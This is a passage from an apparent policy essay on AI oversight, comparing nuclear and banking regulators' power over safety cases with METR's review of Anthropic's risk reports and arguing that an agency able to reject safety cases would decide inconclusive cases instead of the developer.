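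In the third approach, the developer makes the safety case and an outsider judges it. Behrens and Özcan explain that Britain's nuclear regulator reviews operators' safety cases, which operators must update after significant changes. National regulators also control the licences to build and run a plant, so an operator that fails to persuade them cannot proceed. METR had no such power when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and the models were already in use.

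Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside AI companies, modelled on bank supervision, would give reviewers better access to the evidence. Bank supervisors can also order a bank to change its practices. If AI evaluators could only publish their findings, the developer would still decide what to do when the evidence was inconclusive. If an agency could reject a safety case, provided it gave reasons and the developer could appeal, the agency would make that decision instead, without having to prove that a catastrophe is likely.
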